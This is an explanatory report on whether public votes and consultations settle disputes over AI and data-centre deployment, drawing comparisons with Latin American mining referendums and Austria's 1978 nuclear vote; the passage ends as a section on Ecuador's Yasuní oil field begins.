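# Public consultation and referendums as ways of settling disputes over AI deployment

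## Who decides on AI deployment now, and what a public vote or consultation is meant to settle

A referendum is a vote by a whole electorate on a policy question, and a public consultation is an invitation from an authority or a company to comment on a proposal. Campaigners, officials and some companies have turned to both when people disagree about AI deployment, which means putting an AI system, or the infrastructure it runs on, into use. In 2026, leaders of Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, voted narrowly to rezone woodland for Project Sail, a $17 billion data-centre campus. Opponents collected more than 11,000 signatures to force a referendum, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026). On 12 January 2027, the county's voters will decide whether to repeal the rezoning and ban data centres countywide.

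### Who decides today

Coweta's voters can block a data center, but they have no say over the models that would run in it, because different decision-makers control models, rules and sites.

The few companies that make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, decide when to release a model, to whom and with which safeguards. In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) says that a small number of companies, and an even smaller number of people inside them, control deployment. It calls this a crisis of structural legitimacy, and distinguishes it from the procedural crisis around data centres, where residents take part in a process but have little influence on its outcome.

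Legislatures write the rules that companies must follow, and regulators enforce them. These rules can change quickly. Colorado, for example, has already repealed and replaced its AI law. Local councils use zoning and permits to decide where data centres can be built, though voters in the United States can sometimes overrule them. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counted 46 results that limited development and one that favoured it.

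A finding about data-centre votes applies only partly to frontier AI. People may well campaign and respond to defeat in similar ways, but the power to decide is different. If a county refuses a data centre, the company can still build elsewhere and release the same model to the same users, including those in the county.

### How far people trust the deciders

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

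Doubt about government rose overall, although it fell among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that the doubtful share went from 54% to 74% among Democrats and from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency changed hands between the two surveys, so some of what looks like an opinion about AI regulation is probably an opinion about who is in office. But partisanship can't explain all of the doubt. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll in which about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to handle it.

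There is less agreement on who should decide instead. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* survey offered a choice between the federal government and the states in early 2026, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were unsure. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* gave registered voters a longer list in December 2025, including the industry itself, and the answers split more evenly: 28% for the industry, 26% for state governments, 24% for Congress and 11% for the president. In September 2026, respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted companies and government to manage AI together, but doubted that companies alone would do it responsibly.

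Americans have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey of 30 countries from spring 2025, in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% and 81% in Singapore. The ranking deserves more weight than the exact percentages, because a Pew survey from the same spring asked about regulating AI "effectively" and found that 44% of Americans expressed trust.

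None of this amounts to a demand for referendums. The closest evidence is a British survey for the innovation charity Nesta, reported by the technology news site TechRound, in which 52% wanted public involvement before AI enters public services and 20% would leave such decisions to technical specialists. "Public involvement" could mean a binding vote or only a comment form.

### The instruments

Three features separate the main instruments: who sets the question, who takes part, and what the result obliges anyone to do.

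| Instrument | Who sets the question | Who takes part | What the result obliges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding referendum | Usually a government or legislature | The whole electorate | The authority must carry it out, within the limits of higher law |
| Advisory referendum | Usually a government or legislature | The whole electorate | Nothing in law, though ignoring it may cost politicians their seats |
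| Citizens' initiative | Petitioners, who force a referendum by collecting a required number of signatures | Those who sign, then the whole electorate | Depends on the law that allows it; often binding |
| Public consultation | The authority or company that asks | Whoever chooses to answer | At most, to consider the answers; the decision stays with whoever asked |
| Prior consultation | The state, about a measure it plans | The indigenous peoples whom the measure would affect | The state must consult in good faith and seek agreement; in general there is no veto |
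| Citizens' assembly | The body that commissions it | A group chosen by lot to mirror the population, which hears evidence and deliberates | Usually nothing beyond a reply to its recommendations |

Prior consultation rests on Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a 1989 treaty that binds only the states that have ratified it. Prior consultation is the only instrument in the table that selects participants by whether a measure affects them. A referendum uses an existing electorate. This works tolerably for a data centre, whose noise and water use mostly affect people nearby, though its effect on electricity bills can reach further. A referendum is poorly suited to decisions about a frontier model, because the model affects users, workers and bystanders in many countries at once and no existing electorate matches that group.

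Setting the question is also harder for models. Steven Boykey Sidley, who writes Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* column, argues that people never consented to AI and that the matter should go to a vote, but admits that he has no idea what the ballot question would be. A question about one named model might be out of date before polling day, because companies replace their models every few months. A question about rules, such as whether models above some level of capability should need a licence, would stay relevant for longer. But voters would then be legislating, and someone would still have to apply the rule to each release.

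In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts work out the implementation. Rose, a technology-policy fellow at Georgetown University who has worked on governance at Meta, favours assemblies and consultations over referendums. Dividing the work this way seems workable for broad priorities, such as whether to put children's safety ahead of speed. It is harder for a decision to release a model, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on how large it is, a technical question on which the experts themselves may disagree.

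The well-known weakness of non-binding consultations is that organisers can ignore them. People who live near proposed data centres often report that companies consult them and then carry on as before. IHRB calls this practice extractive because the company gathers information but shares no power. IHRB judges a consultation by whether it changes the outcome. This test is a little too strict, since an honest consultation can leave the original plan intact if the objections are weak. It is more convincing when applied to many consultations together, because if no plan ever changes, they were probably for show.

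### Legitimising a decision and defusing a dispute

Advocates of public votes often conflate two aims. One is to make people believe that the authorities made a decision properly and that it deserves acceptance, which political scientists call perceived legitimacy. The other is to get people to stop fighting about the decision.

A referendum can produce a legitimate decision without ending the dispute. Suppose a school district holds one on whether to put an AI tutor in every classroom, and 53% vote yes. Nearly everyone agrees that the question was clear and the count honest. But the parents who lost still think the tutor is bad for their children, so they run candidates for the school board who promise to remove it.

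Suppose the district skips the vote, posts a comment form for ten days in August and installs the tutor in September. Most parents think the consultation was a sham. But the woman who led the opposition takes a job in another state, nobody replaces her, and by Christmas nobody comes to the meetings. The dispute is over, even though hardly anyone thinks the district decided properly.

Whether people keep campaigning after a decision is therefore weak evidence of whether they accept it. A better measure is losers' consent, which is acceptance of a decision by those who wanted the opposite. The winners' opinion of the process is not very informative, since people rarely complain about a procedure that gave them what they wanted. A fair vote ought to make defeat easier to accept, and researchers can test this by experiment.

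Losers can consent to a result without changing their minds or falling silent. The parents who run for the school board are still working within the rules under which they lost. They would be withholding consent if they refused to recognise the count or sabotaged the tutor. Lawsuits are harder to classify. Someone who sues over an allegedly rigged count rejects the vote, while a developer who sues to finish a project approved before the rules changed may accept the new rules for later projects. In AI disputes the loser is often a company, which had no vote. It may comply because it fears the penalty or has another site available, and these reasons have little to do with legitimacy.

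Rose is optimistic that regular public input rebuilds trust. His main figure comes from Taiwan, where Audrey Tang, the former digital minister, found that citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the government introduced new ways of taking part. But a new party took power in 2016, and the government's handling of the pandemic was popular in 2020, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from participation. The figure also measures trust in general, not whether people who lost a particular argument accepted the result.

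### Outlet or occasion

There are two competing predictions about how a vote affects mobilisation (organising and pressing a claim by petition, campaign, protest, lawsuit or vote).

On the outlet view, people protest and sue because they have no better way to be heard, and a vote gives them one. They put their energy into the campaign, and once the votes are counted, most of them drop the dispute, including many who lost.

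On the organising view, a vote prompts activity that would not otherwise happen. Opponents of a project may be numerous but scattered, and a ballot gives them a yes-or-no question and a date to work towards. To win, they need volunteers, money and lists of supporters, which they still have after the vote. Activists elsewhere can copy the method. Volunteers for the Coweta petition spent the summer collecting signatures in parking lots, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution already describes the petition as a road map for other Georgia communities.

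Both views imply that activity will rise during the campaign, so the way to tell them apart is to look at what happens after the vote. If the outlet view is right, protests and lawsuits should fall below their level before anyone proposed a vote. If the organising view is right, they should stay above that level, or the same people should turn to a new target. Each view could also be right about different people, with most voters dropping the issue while a small core keeps campaigning.

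Comparing places that voted with places that didn't will tend to make the organising view look stronger than it is. A citizens' initiative happens only where opponents are already strong enough to gather the signatures, and an authority may call a referendum because a protest has grown too large to ignore. In both cases, strong mobilisation came before the vote and helped cause it. Timing also matters because opinion can change quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed largely the same panel twice in 2026, and opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July.

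### Five questions for each case

Five questions make it possible to compare a mining vote in the Andes with a British consultation on copyright.

- Who called it? A government that calls a vote can choose the wording and the moment. Petitioners who force one have already organised, which affects how to read everything that follows.
- What could it decide? A result may bind, advise or come too late. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that state law in many cases shields projects with existing approvals from new local measures, because the developer has vested rights, a legal claim to finish what the authorities approved under the old rules.
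- What did the losers do? They may comply, campaign for a reversal, go to court, move the project or simply ignore the result. Their stated reasons matter where there is a record of them.
- Did mobilisation rise or fall? The useful comparison is between the period before anyone proposed the process and the period after it ended, in the same place and, where possible, in neighbouring ones.
- Who was visible to voters? Stakeholder visibility is how easily the public can identify who makes, pays for, uses and is affected by an AI deployment. Data centres often score badly on this. In the European Union, IHRB reports, technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions that keep individual data centres' energy and water figures from residents, researchers and journalists. With a frontier model the maker's name is usually famous, and it is the people affected who are hard to identify.

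## Mining in Colombia and Peru: local votes and consultations as occasions for organising

Towns in Latin America started voting on mines in 2002, long before the American data-centre votes of 2026, so mining offers better evidence of what people do in the years after a vote. The towns usually hold a *consulta popular*, a popular vote that Latin American law provides for and that municipalities have also used to decide on oil projects.

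### La Colosa: two votes and a third that never took place

In 2006 AngloGold Ashanti, a British-South African company, obtained concessions to mine gold in Cajamarca, a municipality in Tolima, Colombia. It estimated that the La Colosa deposit held more than 30 million ounces, enough for one of the largest gold mines in the world. Dietz (2017), in *Direkte Demokratie in Konflikten um Bergbau in Lateinamerika*, traced the dispute through interviews with activists, councillors, officials and company staff. Opposition began as soon as the plans became public in 2007 and 2008, several years before anyone proposed a vote. Farmers, students, business owners and environmental groups from Cajamarca and the nearby municipalities of Piedras and Ibagué feared for their water and their livelihoods. In 2011 they formed a joint environmental committee and began yearly marches, which drew more than 60,000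 people in 2015 and 2016.

Piedras voted first. AngloGold wanted to put a basin for the mine's toxic waste water there, and began testing the soil in late 2012. In January 2013 villagers blocked the bridge that was the only way in for several weeks, until riot police cleared it. Meanwhile smallholders and farm labourers allied with the owners of the big rice estates, who also saw the mine as a threat to their livelihoods. An international human-rights group pointed them to videos and articles about earlier votes in Peru and Argentina, an organisation in Bogotá advised them on the law, and the mayor and council agreed to hold a consulta. In the vote on 28 July 2013, turnout was 58.9% and 98.8% voted against mining, according to GLOCON's *Popular consultations concerning mining in Latin America* (2018), a table kept by Dietz's research group in Berlin.

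Neither the national government nor AngloGold recognised the result. But the company moved every part of the project, including the waste, into Cajamarca. So Piedras had won, partly to its neighbour's disadvantage, and in 2014 activists in Cajamarca and Ibagué decided to seek votes of their own.

The mining company could move the basin to a neighbouring area, as a developer can move a data centre after a county refuses it. A refusal in Cajamarca was much more costly because the company couldn't move the gold.

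The first attempt to hold a consulta in Cajamarca failed in February 2015, when ten of the eleven councillors voted against it. Members of the environmental committee told Dietz that AngloGold had written to the councillors two months earlier and threatened to withdraw its money from local development projects if they approved it. The procuraduría, a state body that oversees public officials, had also warned them that they could face proceedings for abuse of office, since mining lay outside their powers.

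A national law of July 2015 then allowed citizens to start a consulta by petition. The committee needed 1,608 valid signatures within six months. In February 2016 it collected more than 4,800 in two weeks, of which the electoral office accepted 3,364. This time the council approved the vote by eight to three. The mayor supported the mine but had to set a date. After AngloGold sued, the highest administrative court suspended the vote, then allowed it with a reworded question.

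On 26 March 2017 voters answered whether they agreed to mining projects and activities in the municipality. Colombia's electoral office, the Registraduría (2025), lists 6,296 voters out of 16,312 eligible, with 6,165 voting No and 76 voting Yes. Turnout was 38.6%, just above the one-third that the law requires. (GLOCON gives slightly different percentages because it leaves out 55 spoiled or unmarked ballots.)

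Opponents of the vote had called for a boycott, which was a sensible tactic because even a Yes vote counted towards the turnout needed to make the result valid. The 98% No vote is therefore a poor measure of local opinion. The BBC's *Colombia minister in battle over Cajamarca mining ban* reports that 98% of residents voted against the mine, but the No voters were 38% of those eligible. Nobody knows how many of the 10,016 who stayed away supported the mine and how many didn't care.

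Ibagué, a city of nearly 600,000 people, never voted. Its new mayor had promised the local committee a consulta during his election campaign, and the council approved it by ten votes to nine. Two weeks before polling day, the administrative court suspended it after members of a miners' association sued to defend their right to work. The committees in Ibagué and Cajamarca responded by organising marches and public meetings between October and December 2016 to demand their votes.

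### Who had to obey the result

Under Colombian law a valid consulta binds the local government, which must turn the result into an ordinance. That rule did not settle whether a municipality could decide about minerals. The day after the Cajamarca vote, the mining minister, Germán Arce, argued that the result could not change the law, because a town hall controls the surface and national authorities control what lies beneath, according to Colombia Reports. The BBC reported that he also said the decision could not apply retroactively to a company that already held an exploration licence. American developers make the same kind of vested-rights argument when a county changes its zoning.

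AngloGold conceded more than the minister did. In its *Comunicado Abril 2017* (AngloGold Ashanti Colombia, 2017), the company accepted the position the community had expressed but insisted that mining and farming could coexist. It stopped all work on the project until mining had "certainty" in Colombia and Tolima.

AngloGold's conduct is at least as consistent with waiting as with the losers' consent its statement suggests. The statement cited institutional and political obstacles as well as the vote, and the company kept its mining title. It had also tried to stop the vote in court, although The Christian Science Monitor's *Colombian municipality seeks local self-determination to protect mining* reports that the company did not campaign against it, for fear of seeming to meddle in local democracy.

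In October 2016, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that municipalities could hold votes on mining, even if the result might be a ban. In October 2018, it reversed its position and ruled that they could not use a consulta to ban extraction. The oil company Mansarovar Energy brought the 2018 case, which concerned Cumaral, a municipality that had voted 7,475 to 194 against oil drilling in June 2017.

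Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 40* (2018) sets out the court's reasoning. Under the constitution, the state owns the subsoil, and the royalties benefit the whole nation. A municipality may hold votes only on matters within its own powers. These include land use, but the court held that the Cumaral question was in substance a ban on extraction, and so a decision about the state's property. It voided the lower court's approval of the question and everything that followed from it. It also admitted that Colombia had no adequate way for citizens to take part in such decisions, and urged Congress to create one that gave municipalities no veto.

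One judge, Alberto Rojas Ríos, dissented. He objected that the people of Cumaral had already voted under a lawful procedure, that the company had not taken part in the earlier proceedings where it could have challenged the question, and that the ruling left local autonomy without substance. Marín Castillo argues in *Consultas populares mineras* that this decision and another in 2019 ruled out votes on mining altogether and contradicted the court's own theory of precedent.

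The majority's point about powers is reasonable, since a few thousand voters would otherwise be deciding what happens to royalties that belong to everyone in Colombia. The timing is harder to defend, because people organised and voted under rules the court had upheld, and only afterwards learned that the rules did not allow what they had done. A national vote avoids the problem of powers, as Ecuador's 2023 vote on oil drilling in the Yasuní national park did. The Colombian objection would apply more strongly to a town vote on the release of a frontier model, because nearly everyone affected would live somewhere else.

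The ruling quickly stopped some votes. The administrative court cancelled San Bernardo's, which was due ten days after the ruling. Fusagasugá went ahead with its own vote on the day San Bernardo's had been due, and in November the municipality of San Lorenzo held one without the electoral office, with a turnout of 53.5%. Lack of money had already stopped more votes than the ruling did. GLOCON lists five that towns cancelled or postponed because they couldn't pay for them.

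### Cajamarca nine years later

AngloGold did no significant exploration at La Colosa after 2017. According to Caracol Radio's *La empresa Mineros S.A. será dueña de un nuevo proyecto de exploración* (2026), the company declared force majeure, which excuses an owner from its obligations when outside events prevent work. It gave delays in environmental permits as the official reason and did not mention the vote. In late 2024 the environment ministry refused to remove land from a protected forest reserve for the mine, and AngloGold sued to overturn the refusal. The lawsuit suggests that the company had not fully accepted the result of Cajamarca's vote.

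In March 2025, a resident of the town registered a citizens' initiative to declare certain properties of public utility, according to the Registraduría's *Resolución 001 de 2025* (2025). More than 5,000 people signed it, roughly as many as had signed the petition for the 2017 vote. In March 2026 the council adopted it as an ordinance that gives conservation and farming priority on 33 of AngloGold's plots.

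That same month AngloGold agreed to sell the subsidiary that owns La Colosa to Mineros S.A., a Colombian company, as AngloGold Ashanti's *Greenfields projects, Colombia* confirms. Mineros agreed to pay $10 million at closing and up to $60 million more, depending on how much ore the authorities approve for mining, which they have not yet done. Mineros promised to go ahead only with regulatory clarity, an environmental permit and a genuine consensus in the community, and has since renamed the project Proyecto Tolima.

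Opponents didn't think a new owner changed anything. In AIDA's *Neither AngloGold Ashanti nor Mineros S.A* (2026), a coalition of lawyers insists that Cajamarca has already decided. The town's mayor was more worried about the national government. He told Caracol Radio (*Compra de La Colosa por Mineros S.A. genera sorpresa y preocupación*, 2026) that in September 2025 the mining agency had refused to extend the suspension and had ordered the owner to resume exploration, without notifying the municipality.

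Caracol Radio's *Mineros S.A.S. emprende ofensiva jurídica para reactivar La Colosa en Cajamarca, Tolima* (2026) reports that by August Mineros had requested a conciliation hearing, a first step towards a lawsuit, to get the ordinance on the 33 plots repealed. The company called the ordinance arbitrary and also wanted compensation. Cristian Murillo, a councillor who had led the effort to pass the ordinance, replied in Caracol Radio's *Los derechos no se concilian* (2026) that the town had nothing to negotiate because it had already voted. He and his colleagues prepared a legal defence and announced protests.

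The company has also been trying persuasion. In November, Gómez Villegas reported that the company was considering a smaller mine (*Mineros evalúa operación de menor escala para desarrollar el proyecto de oro*, 2026). In early December the project's manager, Jaime Eduardo Reyes, presented it at a mining congress in Ibagué. He told Caracol Radio that he could win over the people who had voted No, and that even a president has to go back to the voters (*En Ibagué se debaten los retos del sector en el Primer Congreso*, 2026).

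His hope has some basis. The town's economy fell sharply when AngloGold left, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and a nine-year-old vote is weak evidence of what people want today. Another consulta would be the clearest way for Mineros to show that Cajamarca's residents have changed their minds, but the rulings that freed mining companies from such votes also took away that option.

The company cannot dig for now because the highest administrative court has refused to lift the environment ministry's restrictions while the main lawsuit continues, as Caracol Radio's *Consejo de Estado negó medidas cautelares para avanzar con el proyecto* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026. The legal obstacle in that case is the forest reserve, so it is uncertain how much of the nine-year delay is due to the vote. The ministry, the town and the company have all acted with the vote in mind, however.

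On mobilisation, Cajamarca fits the organising view better than the outlet view. Eight years after the vote, people there could still gather enough signatures for a petition, get an ordinance passed and call protests, and they started doing so before Mineros arrived. The quiet years in between are harder to judge because nobody has published a yearly count of protests. Opponents also still had something to organise against, because AngloGold did not give up its title in 2017. If it had, the committee might well have dissolved.

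The townspeople always knew whom they were fighting. One company owned the deposit, its plans were on a map, and the people whose water was at risk lived downstream. When the deposit changed hands, everyone learned the new owner's name within days.

### Ninety-seven votes against mining

The votes on La Colosa are part of a series of local votes on mining that began in Tambogrande, in northern Peru, in June 2002. The table below compares the two Tolima votes with the three that Dietz considers most important for the spread of such votes. Turnout and vote shares come from GLOCON.

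| Vote | Turnout | Against mining | Binding | What happened to the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tambogrande, Peru, 2002 | 69% | 93.9% | No | The ministry withdrew the company's licences in late 2003, officially over procedural faults |
| Esquel, Argentina, 2003 | 75% | 81% | Yes | The province banned cyanide in open-pit mining, and the project stopped |
| Sipakapa, Guatemala, 2005 | 45% | 95.5% | No | The mine went ahead |
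| Piedras, Colombia, 2013 | 58.9% | 98.8% | Yes | The company moved the waste basin to Cajamarca |
| Cajamarca, Colombia, 2017 | 38.3% | 98.8% | Yes | The company stopped work, and sold the project in 2026 |

The binding votes in the table appear to have affected the projects more than the non-binding ones, but five cases are too few to establish this. The Tambogrande project ended after a non-binding vote, although Dietz finds no proof that the vote was the cause. It is also unclear which votes count as binding. The group classifies the Piedras and Cajamarca votes as binding, even though the national government denied that either vote bound anyone except the municipality.

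By December 2018 GLOCON had recorded 97 completed votes on mining in six countries, 72 of them in Guatemala. It classifies 18 as legally binding and 12 as not binding. The status of another 66, all in Guatemala, is unclear, and one Colombian vote was awaiting a court ruling. Voters rejected mining in every vote with a recorded result. Support was highest in the Peruvian district of Torata, at 20%, and nearly as high in Esquel and Loncopué, both in Argentina. In the other votes with recorded results, more than 92% of voters rejected mining.

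These lopsided results reflect where votes happen more than what Latin Americans think of mining. Activists put their effort into towns where they expect to win, and supporters of a mine have good reason to skip a vote they expect to lose. The Christian Science Monitor adds that few Colombian municipalities had good enough relations with multinational companies to want to back them at the polls. But mining supporters have started to call for votes too. The provincial government of Chubut, where Esquel lies, considered a vote on lifting the cyanide ban, and supporters of a gold mine in San Fernando, Ecuador, gathered signatures for a vote of their own. Neither vote had taken place by the end of 2018.

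### How such votes arise and spread, and what they change

Dietz begins her explanation with slow changes in the law. In the 1980s and 1990s, many Latin American countries became democracies and wrote popular votes into their constitutions and municipal codes, as Colombia did in 1991 and 1994. Governments also rewrote their mining laws to attract investors, and control over mining gradually shifted to the national government. People thus gained a legal right to take part, but found that the state ignored it. She thinks this gap between law and practice matters more than the right itself, because a group that demands a vote can use the same campaign to oppose the mine and expose the state's failure to follow its own law.

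A legal right to a vote leads to one only when activists have an opportunity to use it. In Cajamarca the opportunity came from the 2015 law on petitions, and in Ibagué from the election of a sympathetic mayor. Activists can also create the opportunity themselves, as in Piedras, where the consulta grew out of the bridge blockade. They also need allies in office, because a Colombian municipal council has to approve the vote and, before 2015, only a mayor could start one.

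The method then spreads to other conflicts, sometimes through direct contact, as when organisations that work in several countries introduce it in new places. After Tambogrande, Peruvian opponents of mining founded a national network, Red Muqui, partly to exchange experience with votes. The method also spreads among people who never meet. Residents of Piedras, for example, watched videos about Tambogrande and Esquel.

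Communities copy votes that seem to work, but a vote that fails can also be a model. Ibagué and Cajamarca committed to their own votes only after Piedras had forced AngloGold to change its plans. In Guatemala, about 70 more votes followed the one in Sipakapa, even though it had failed to stop the mine.

The dates of the Colombian votes also suggest that towns copied one another. After Cajamarca voted in March 2017, four more towns voted on mining by early October, and GLOCON lists another 16 that had started preparing to vote. But the 2015 petition law and the 2016 court ruling had made votes easier throughout the country, so some of these towns would probably have voted even if Cajamarca had not.

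Dietz finds that the votes affected both the mine and the politics around it. The vote in Piedras changed the project's design. The timetable also slipped, and in 2016 AngloGold still expected to start producing gold, but not until between 2023 and 2025. The votes started a new dispute over whether a town or the nation should decide about mines.

She is most confident about mobilisation. In Ibagué the committee worked through neighbourhood groups, schools, churches, parents' associations and sports clubs, and made mining a public issue although the city never got to vote on it. She takes this as support for the political scientist Birgit Sauer's argument that the campaign before a vote matters more politically than the vote itself. A member of the Cajamarca committee similarly told her that the vote was only one moment in the process.

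Dietz notes that farm labourers and smallholders started the campaign in Piedras, in answer to critics who often object that direct democracy favours educated people with time and money. That is a fair reply to the claim that poor people cannot take part, but the campaign also relied on wealthy rice growers, lawyers in the capital and an international organisation. She grants that such votes take stamina, legal knowledge and a good deal of money. They can also be dangerous. Before the Cajamarca vote, supporters of the mine publicly accused committee members of being close to the guerrillas.

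Her study came out in April 2017, within weeks of the Cajamarca vote, so most of what it describes is activity before a vote. Both the outlet view and the organising view predict a surge at that stage, so the study gives little help in deciding between them. It also covers only one conflict, supplemented by other researchers' case studies, and uses interviews instead of protest counts.

The data for a comparison with places that did not vote may exist. Dietz cites a monitoring group that counted 37 mining conflicts in Mexico and 36 in Chile in 2016, and her group's table lists no votes in either country. But Mexico and Chile differ from Guatemala and Colombia in many other ways, so the comparison would need care.

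### Peru's prior consultation law

Peru's government chose to require consultation rather than recognise local votes, and none of the six Peruvian votes in the GLOCON table was binding. In 2011, two years after deadly clashes between police and indigenous protesters near Bagua, in the Amazon region, Peru passed a law implementing the duty of prior consultation under ILO Convention 169. An authority planning a measure must identify the indigenous peoples the measure would affect, inform them, give them time to discuss it among themselves, and then negotiate with the aim of agreement. Any agreement is binding. If the two sides fail to agree, the authority decides, but it must still protect the peoples' collective rights.

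In practice, discussion tends to be about the terms on which a project will go ahead, so it is a much weaker tool than a consulta for a community that wants no mine at all.

In *Conflict Transformation through Prior Consultation?* (2015), Almut Schilling-Vacaflor and Riccarda Flemmer doubt that the law can turn violent disputes into peaceful ones. They point out that the government that is supposed to run a fair consultation also wants the investment, that companies and officials have far more money and expertise than the communities, and that the communities do not share in the final decision. On this account, the problem is how the state has set up consultation, and a government willing to share power could do better.

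In *The Politics of Extraction* (2022), Maiah Jaskoski studied conflicts over mining, oil and gas in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru. She found that communities organise over whether a consultation takes place and who is included, as well as within the consultation itself. Some groups campaign to make the state hold a consultation, or to be added to the list of those it must consult. Others refuse to take part, because a project that legally needs a consultation or public hearing may stall without one. A boycott can therefore be a form of mobilisation, and low attendance is not necessarily a sign of apathy.

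Her findings fit what happened in Tolima, where the suspension of two votes led to street protests. They support the organising view, though the procedure gives people something to organise around whether or not it gives them any power.

### Why Switzerland looks different

There is counter-evidence from Switzerland, where votes are routine. In *Direct Democracy: Protest Catalyst or Protest Alternative?* (2013), Matthias Fatke and Markus Freitag examined whether people protest more or less where they can easily force a vote. Swiss cantons suit the question because they share a national political system but differ in how easily citizens can launch initiatives and referendums. The study combined individual survey data with a measure of each canton's rules in a multilevel model, which separates differences between people from differences between the places they live in. People in cantons with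 more extensive direct democracy were less likely to protest, which supports the view that votes give discontent an outlet other than protest.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that cantons with strong direct democracy are mostly German-speaking and differ from Geneva or Ticino in political culture as well as rules. Statistical controls can remove some of the cultural difference but probably not all of it.

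Even if the Swiss result is right, it contradicts the Colombian one less than it seems to, because Fatke and Freitag studied protest, which is just one form of mobilisation. Collecting signatures and campaigning in a referendum are others. Easy access to votes could reduce demonstrations while increasing these other activities, so that people organise just as much overall.

The Swiss study also covers a different situation from the Latin American research. It is about people living under rules that always let them seek a vote, so those who lose this year can collect signatures again next year. The Latin American research is about single campaigns, in which opponents of a mine fought for years to get one vote and the government then disputed the result. Such an experience is unlikely to calm people down. One plausible reading is that votes replace protest where people expect to get them and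 expect governments to obey the results, and that votes encourage organising where either expectation fails.

American data-centre votes fall between Colombia's local votes and Peru's prior consultations. Local ballots are familiar in the United States and many are binding, but developers can claim vested rights and challenge a vote in court, as AngloGold did in Cajamarca before the vote took place. Decisions about releasing frontier models are closer to Peru's consultations, since companies may ask for comments but still make the decision. If Peru's experience applies to these releases, inviting comments will do little to reduce opposition, and disputes over whom the company invited may give opponents a new reason to organise.

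## Two national votes on energy projects: Austria in 1978 and Ecuador in 2023

Cajamarca voted on a mine that AngloGold had not yet built. Austrians voted in 1978 on a nuclear power plant that was ready to start, and Ecuadorians voted in 2023 on an oil field that had been producing for about seven years. Both votes were national, so the Colombian dispute over municipal powers did not arise. Public companies owned both projects, so each state had money at stake in a result it would have to carry out. The Austrian plant never started, although the vote was almost a tie, while the Ecuadorian field is still producing oil despite a clear vote to end drilling.

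### Zwentendorf: a finished plant and a near tie

Austria's parliament unanimously ordered the country's first nuclear plant. A group of electricity companies began building it in April 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream from Vienna. It was one of three planned plants and was meant to supply about a tenth of Austria's electricity.

In 1976 the government started a campaign to inform people about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. It set off a public argument instead, and in 1977 large crowds demonstrated against the plant. Opponents ranged from conservative family and heritage groups to the radical left, and they funded their own newspaper with members' money and sales.

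Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted the plant, and his Socialist Party had enough seats to approve it alone. But some of his own party opposed it, the conservative People's Party would not share the responsibility, and an election was due in 1979. He chose a referendum to keep the question out of the election, and he expected to win. He then hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave people who supported nuclear power but opposed Kreisky a reason to vote No.

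On 5 November 1978, Austrians rejected the law that would have allowed the Zwentendorf plant to start by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709 (50.5% to 49.5%), on a turnout of 64%. If about 15,000 No voters had voted Yes, the plant would have opened. The No side owed its majority to Vorarlberg, the province farthest from the plant, where about 85% voted No.

Kreisky accepted the result and stayed in office. On 15 December parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for Austria's energy supply. The referendum had only defeated one law, and without the ban a later parliament could have passed another. In May 1979 Kreisky won the largest majority of his career, so the referendum seems to have done what he wanted even though he lost it.

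### What ended the Austrian dispute

The plant's owners kept it in working order. In 1980, some 421,000 people signed a petition to open it, and 147,000 signed a rival petition to keep it shut. In March 1985, a last attempt to lift the ban failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed in parliament, and the owners began to wind the plant up.

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986 and fallout reached Austria, attempts to reverse the ban gradually stopped. Parliament unanimously confirmed the country's anti-nuclear policy in 1997 and wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999.

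The referendum, and the ban that parliament based on it, kept the plant closed until its owners gave up 13 months before the Chernobyl accident, so the dates don't quite support the view that Chernobyl settled the matter and the vote only postponed it. Chernobyl seems to have changed the minds of the losing side, or at least made their position hopeless, so that no large party would challenge a policy that nearly half the voters had opposed. Even the early years don't show the effect of the vote alone, because the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came less than five months after it and helped the No side.

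If Austrians had narrowly voted Yes, the country might still have given up nuclear power later, at greater cost. Italy had working reactors when Chernobyl exploded, voted against nuclear power in 1987 and then closed them.

The winners kept organising, but against other projects. Hildegard Breiner, who had led the campaign in Vorarlberg with her husband, later fought a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. Freda Meissner-Blau, another prominent opponent of Zwentendorf, became spokeswoman of the Austrian Green Party, which entered parliament in 1986. The organising view predicts this, although Chernobyl and a dispute over a Danube dam in 1984 would have led many of the same people to campaign anyway.

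### Yasuní: ten years to get a vote

Block 43, also called ITT after its Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini oil fields, lies partly inside Yasuní National Park in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The park is home to the Waorani people and to two related groups, the Tagaeri and Taromenane, who avoid contact with outsiders. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave the oil in the ground for good if other countries paid Ecuador $3.6 billion, half of what he expected the oil to earn. They paid very little. In 2013 he dropped the offer, and the National Assembly opened the block to drilling.

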